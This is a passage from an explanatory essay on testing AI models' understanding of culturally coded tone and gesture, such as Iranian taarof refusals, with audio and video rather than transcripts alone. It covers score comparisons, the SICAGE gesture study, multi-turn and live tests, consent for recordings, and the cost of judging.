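| Invented scores | Model A, Iran | Model A, US | Model B, Iran | Model B, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Signal alone | 52% | 74% | 54% | 55% |
| Both | 54% | 80% | 56% | 58% |
| Description | 57% | 84% | 85% | 87% |
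| **Gain (both − transcript)** | **4 points** | **30 points** | **6 points** | **8 points** |

Model A can use an American's tone and expression but gains almost nothing from an Iranian's. A written description of the Iranian cues hardly helps, so it probably hasn't learned what they mean. More training on taarof might help. Model B interprets descriptions well for both countries but does badly with recordings, so its problem is more likely perception. It may need more frames per second or a better audio encoder. Part of the problem could also be that it hasn't learned where to look.

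Averaging the two countries would give Model A a gain of 17 points and Model B a gain of 7. A developer might then choose Model A for an app in Iran, where it is no better than Model B.

Comparing a model's score when it receives only the delivery with its score when it also receives the words shows how it combines the two. For Model A in the United States, adding the words raises the score by six points, from 74% to 80%. If the score had fallen to 55%, the words would have interfered with the model's use of the tone.

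The mismatched recordings show which part of the signal a model relies on. They have no predetermined correct answer, so Iranian judges must watch them too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 70% of the judges follow the voice when it conflicts with the face, but the model does so only 20% of the time. The model could still do well on ordinary recordings, where face and voice agree, but misjudge a driver who smiles while his voice reveals what he really means.

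The evaluation should report local people's gain from the recordings alongside the model's. If Iranian judges score 50% with the transcript alone and 88% with the recordings, they gain 38 points, and a model's gain of 4 points looks poor. The same 4-point gain looks much better if the recordings are unclear and the judges gain only 10 points.

With 100 recordings per country, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so Model A's 4-point gain in Iran could easily be due to chance. Reducing the margin to 4 points would require about 600 recordings per country.

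### Judging what a system produces

A voice assistant, robot or animated character also needs suitable non-verbal behaviour of its own. In *SICAGE*, Gjaci, Sgorbissa and Murino (2026) trained a system to generate gestures that match both a person's speech and a cultural style. They used 106 hours of TED talks by 764 speakers from India, Italy, Japan and Turkey.

The system first learns to identify the speaker's group from the sound and words of the talk. Its training discourages it from relying on the habits of individual speakers. It then generates movement from the speech and what it has learned about the group. Gjaci and colleagues tested it on speakers who were not in the training data. Without this precaution, a system could seem to have learned how Italians gesture when it had only memorized the gestures of a few individuals.

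To check that there was a cultural style to learn, the researchers trained a separate program to guess a new speaker's group from movement alone. It was right about 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The groups differ on average, but the program was wrong about most speakers, so a person's country is a weak guide to how they move.

The researchers then used a program of this kind to score the generated gestures. Their system scored 44.6 out of 100 with the cultural information and 43.4 without it. An older generator scored higher, at 47.1, although its movements were much less like those of real people (their measured difference from real movement was 7.59, compared with 1.03 for the researchers' system). A program that gives higher scores to movements that are easier to classify could favour exaggerated ones.

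Twenty people also rated the gestures for cultural fit. They gave the culturally informed version 6.16 out of 10 and the version without cultural information 5.81. The raters came from various backgrounds and had watched two short talks from each group to learn its style. Their ratings may therefore measure how closely the gestures resembled those talks rather than whether a Turkish or Japanese viewer would find them natural. Gjaci and colleagues recommend raters who know the cultures better.

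The system tracks nine points on the head and upper body but no fingers, so it could represent a hand moving to the chest but not a palm opening for the fare. A TED talk also lacks a relationship like the one the driver and passenger have to manage.

For the taxi scene, the researchers could have the model speak the passenger's line, "No, I couldn't possibly", and mix its recordings with some by Iranian actors. Iranian judges who did not know which recordings were the model's would say whether the passenger really wanted to pay. They should also judge whether the tone suits the relationship, since a tone that suits a young driver might be too casual for an elderly one.

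### Conversations with several turns

A single recording tests whether a model can interpret one offer. Competence in Nejadgholi and colleagues' sense also requires the model to revise its interpretation. The test could first play a ritual refusal and, after the model advises the passenger to insist, play a second refusal that is either ritual or sincere.

| Driver's refusals | Suitable advice |
|---|---|
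| Ritual, then ritual | Offer the money again both times |
| Ritual, then sincere | Offer again, then accept |

A model that has learned to insist once and then give in would get only the bottom row right. Recorded turns are easy to repeat, but the number of sequences grows quickly. Two versions of each of three refusals make eight sequences (2³).

The recorded driver also cannot react to the model's words or tone. Testing such reactions requires live conversations, and the CCU programme included some. People used its dialogue assistant and answered a questionnaire, and staff then annotated recordings of the sessions.

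Live tests tend to be small. In *MINDS*, Sahu, Som and colleagues (2025) collected 31 conversations in which one person spoke Mandarin or Spanish and the other replied in English. The Mandarin conversations involved only 12 Mandarin speakers. Annotators had to consider the speaker's tone when they labelled the norm in each turn and whether the speaker followed it. Sahu and colleagues' system analyses the wording and the situation, so it may have lacked cues that influenced the annotators' labels.

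### Acted or natural recordings?

Actors can say the same words several times with a different meaning each time, which people rarely do in ordinary life. But actors may exaggerate, and judges may recognize politeness from a stage convention that real drivers do not use. Natural recordings avoid this problem, but the words, passenger or traffic will differ between any two, so it is harder to know which difference changed the answer.

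Some behaviour is also rare in natural recordings. Sahu and colleagues found that most turns followed the norm and that violations were concentrated in difficult moments such as criticism and disagreement. A researcher might likewise have to film hundreds of Iranian taxi rides to record a few sincere offers.

The researcher would also need to find out which offers were sincere. The researcher could ask the driver afterwards, but he might say out of politeness that he would gladly have given the ride away. Other Iranians could judge the recording instead, but this would establish only how the offer came across.

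Acted pairs of recordings can show which cue a model misses, and a smaller set of natural recordings can show whether its ability carries over to real drivers. If a model gains 30 points on the acted recordings but doesn't improve on the natural ones, it has probably learned how actors perform politeness.

### Consent and cost

Researchers can remove names from a transcript, but people in a recording can also be identified by their faces and voices. Blurring the faces or altering the voices would protect them, but would also remove cues the test needs. Researchers should therefore tell people before filming whether they will publish the recording, send it to AI companies for testing or allow anyone to train models on it. People should be able to agree to some of these uses and refuse others.

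Everyone in the car needs this choice, including a passenger who says nothing. The choice is much easier to arrange with actors, who can agree to each use in a contract. For the CIRANO pilot, the research ethics office at Schendel and Kerlin's institute reviewed the plan before the students took part.

Videos that people have already posted online are cheaper, but the people in them may never have agreed to be part of a test. The videos can also disappear, and the CCU rules had to allow for posts that users had deleted before a team could download them. If two teams download the data at different times, their systems may be tested on different videos. OpenCCU reduced this problem by distributing copies of the videos under a licence.

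Judging takes time too. If 20 people judged each recording, one hundred sets of four recordings would need 8,000 judgements. At a minute each, that is about 133 hours of work, or 400 hours with separate groups for sound and picture. Detailed annotation takes far longer. For *CASS*, an older collection of spontaneous Mandarin speech, a single transcriber took about 380 hours to fully annotate one hour of sound. A taarof test needs less phonetic detail but many more judges.

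### When is a written test the better choice?

Tests with sight and sound are smaller and more expensive, and critics can reasonably ask whether a few hundred recordings of taxis and lifts reveal much about culture. Such tests cannot support a ranking of countries or a general score for cultural competence. But they can show narrower things that transcripts cannot, such as whether a model's advice changes when only the driver's delivery changes.

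The difference in cost is also smaller than it first appears. Leiter, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExCAM* that written cultural benchmarks already require slow and costly work by human annotators. Once made, fixed recordings are as easy to reuse as written questions. Live conversations are much harder to repeat, so they suit a final check before a product's release better than a comparison of many models.

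Developers can also save money by testing in stages. They could begin with the transcript and description conditions, which need no recordings, and then test only the models that do well on the descriptions with recordings. A model that misinterprets a clear description of the driver's hesitation is unlikely to interpret a recording of it correctly.

A text-only test is still the right choice for a system that only reads and writes, for measuring knowledge of customs in many countries, and for routine checks after each model update. If members of a community do not want strangers to record them, a written test may be the only acceptable one.
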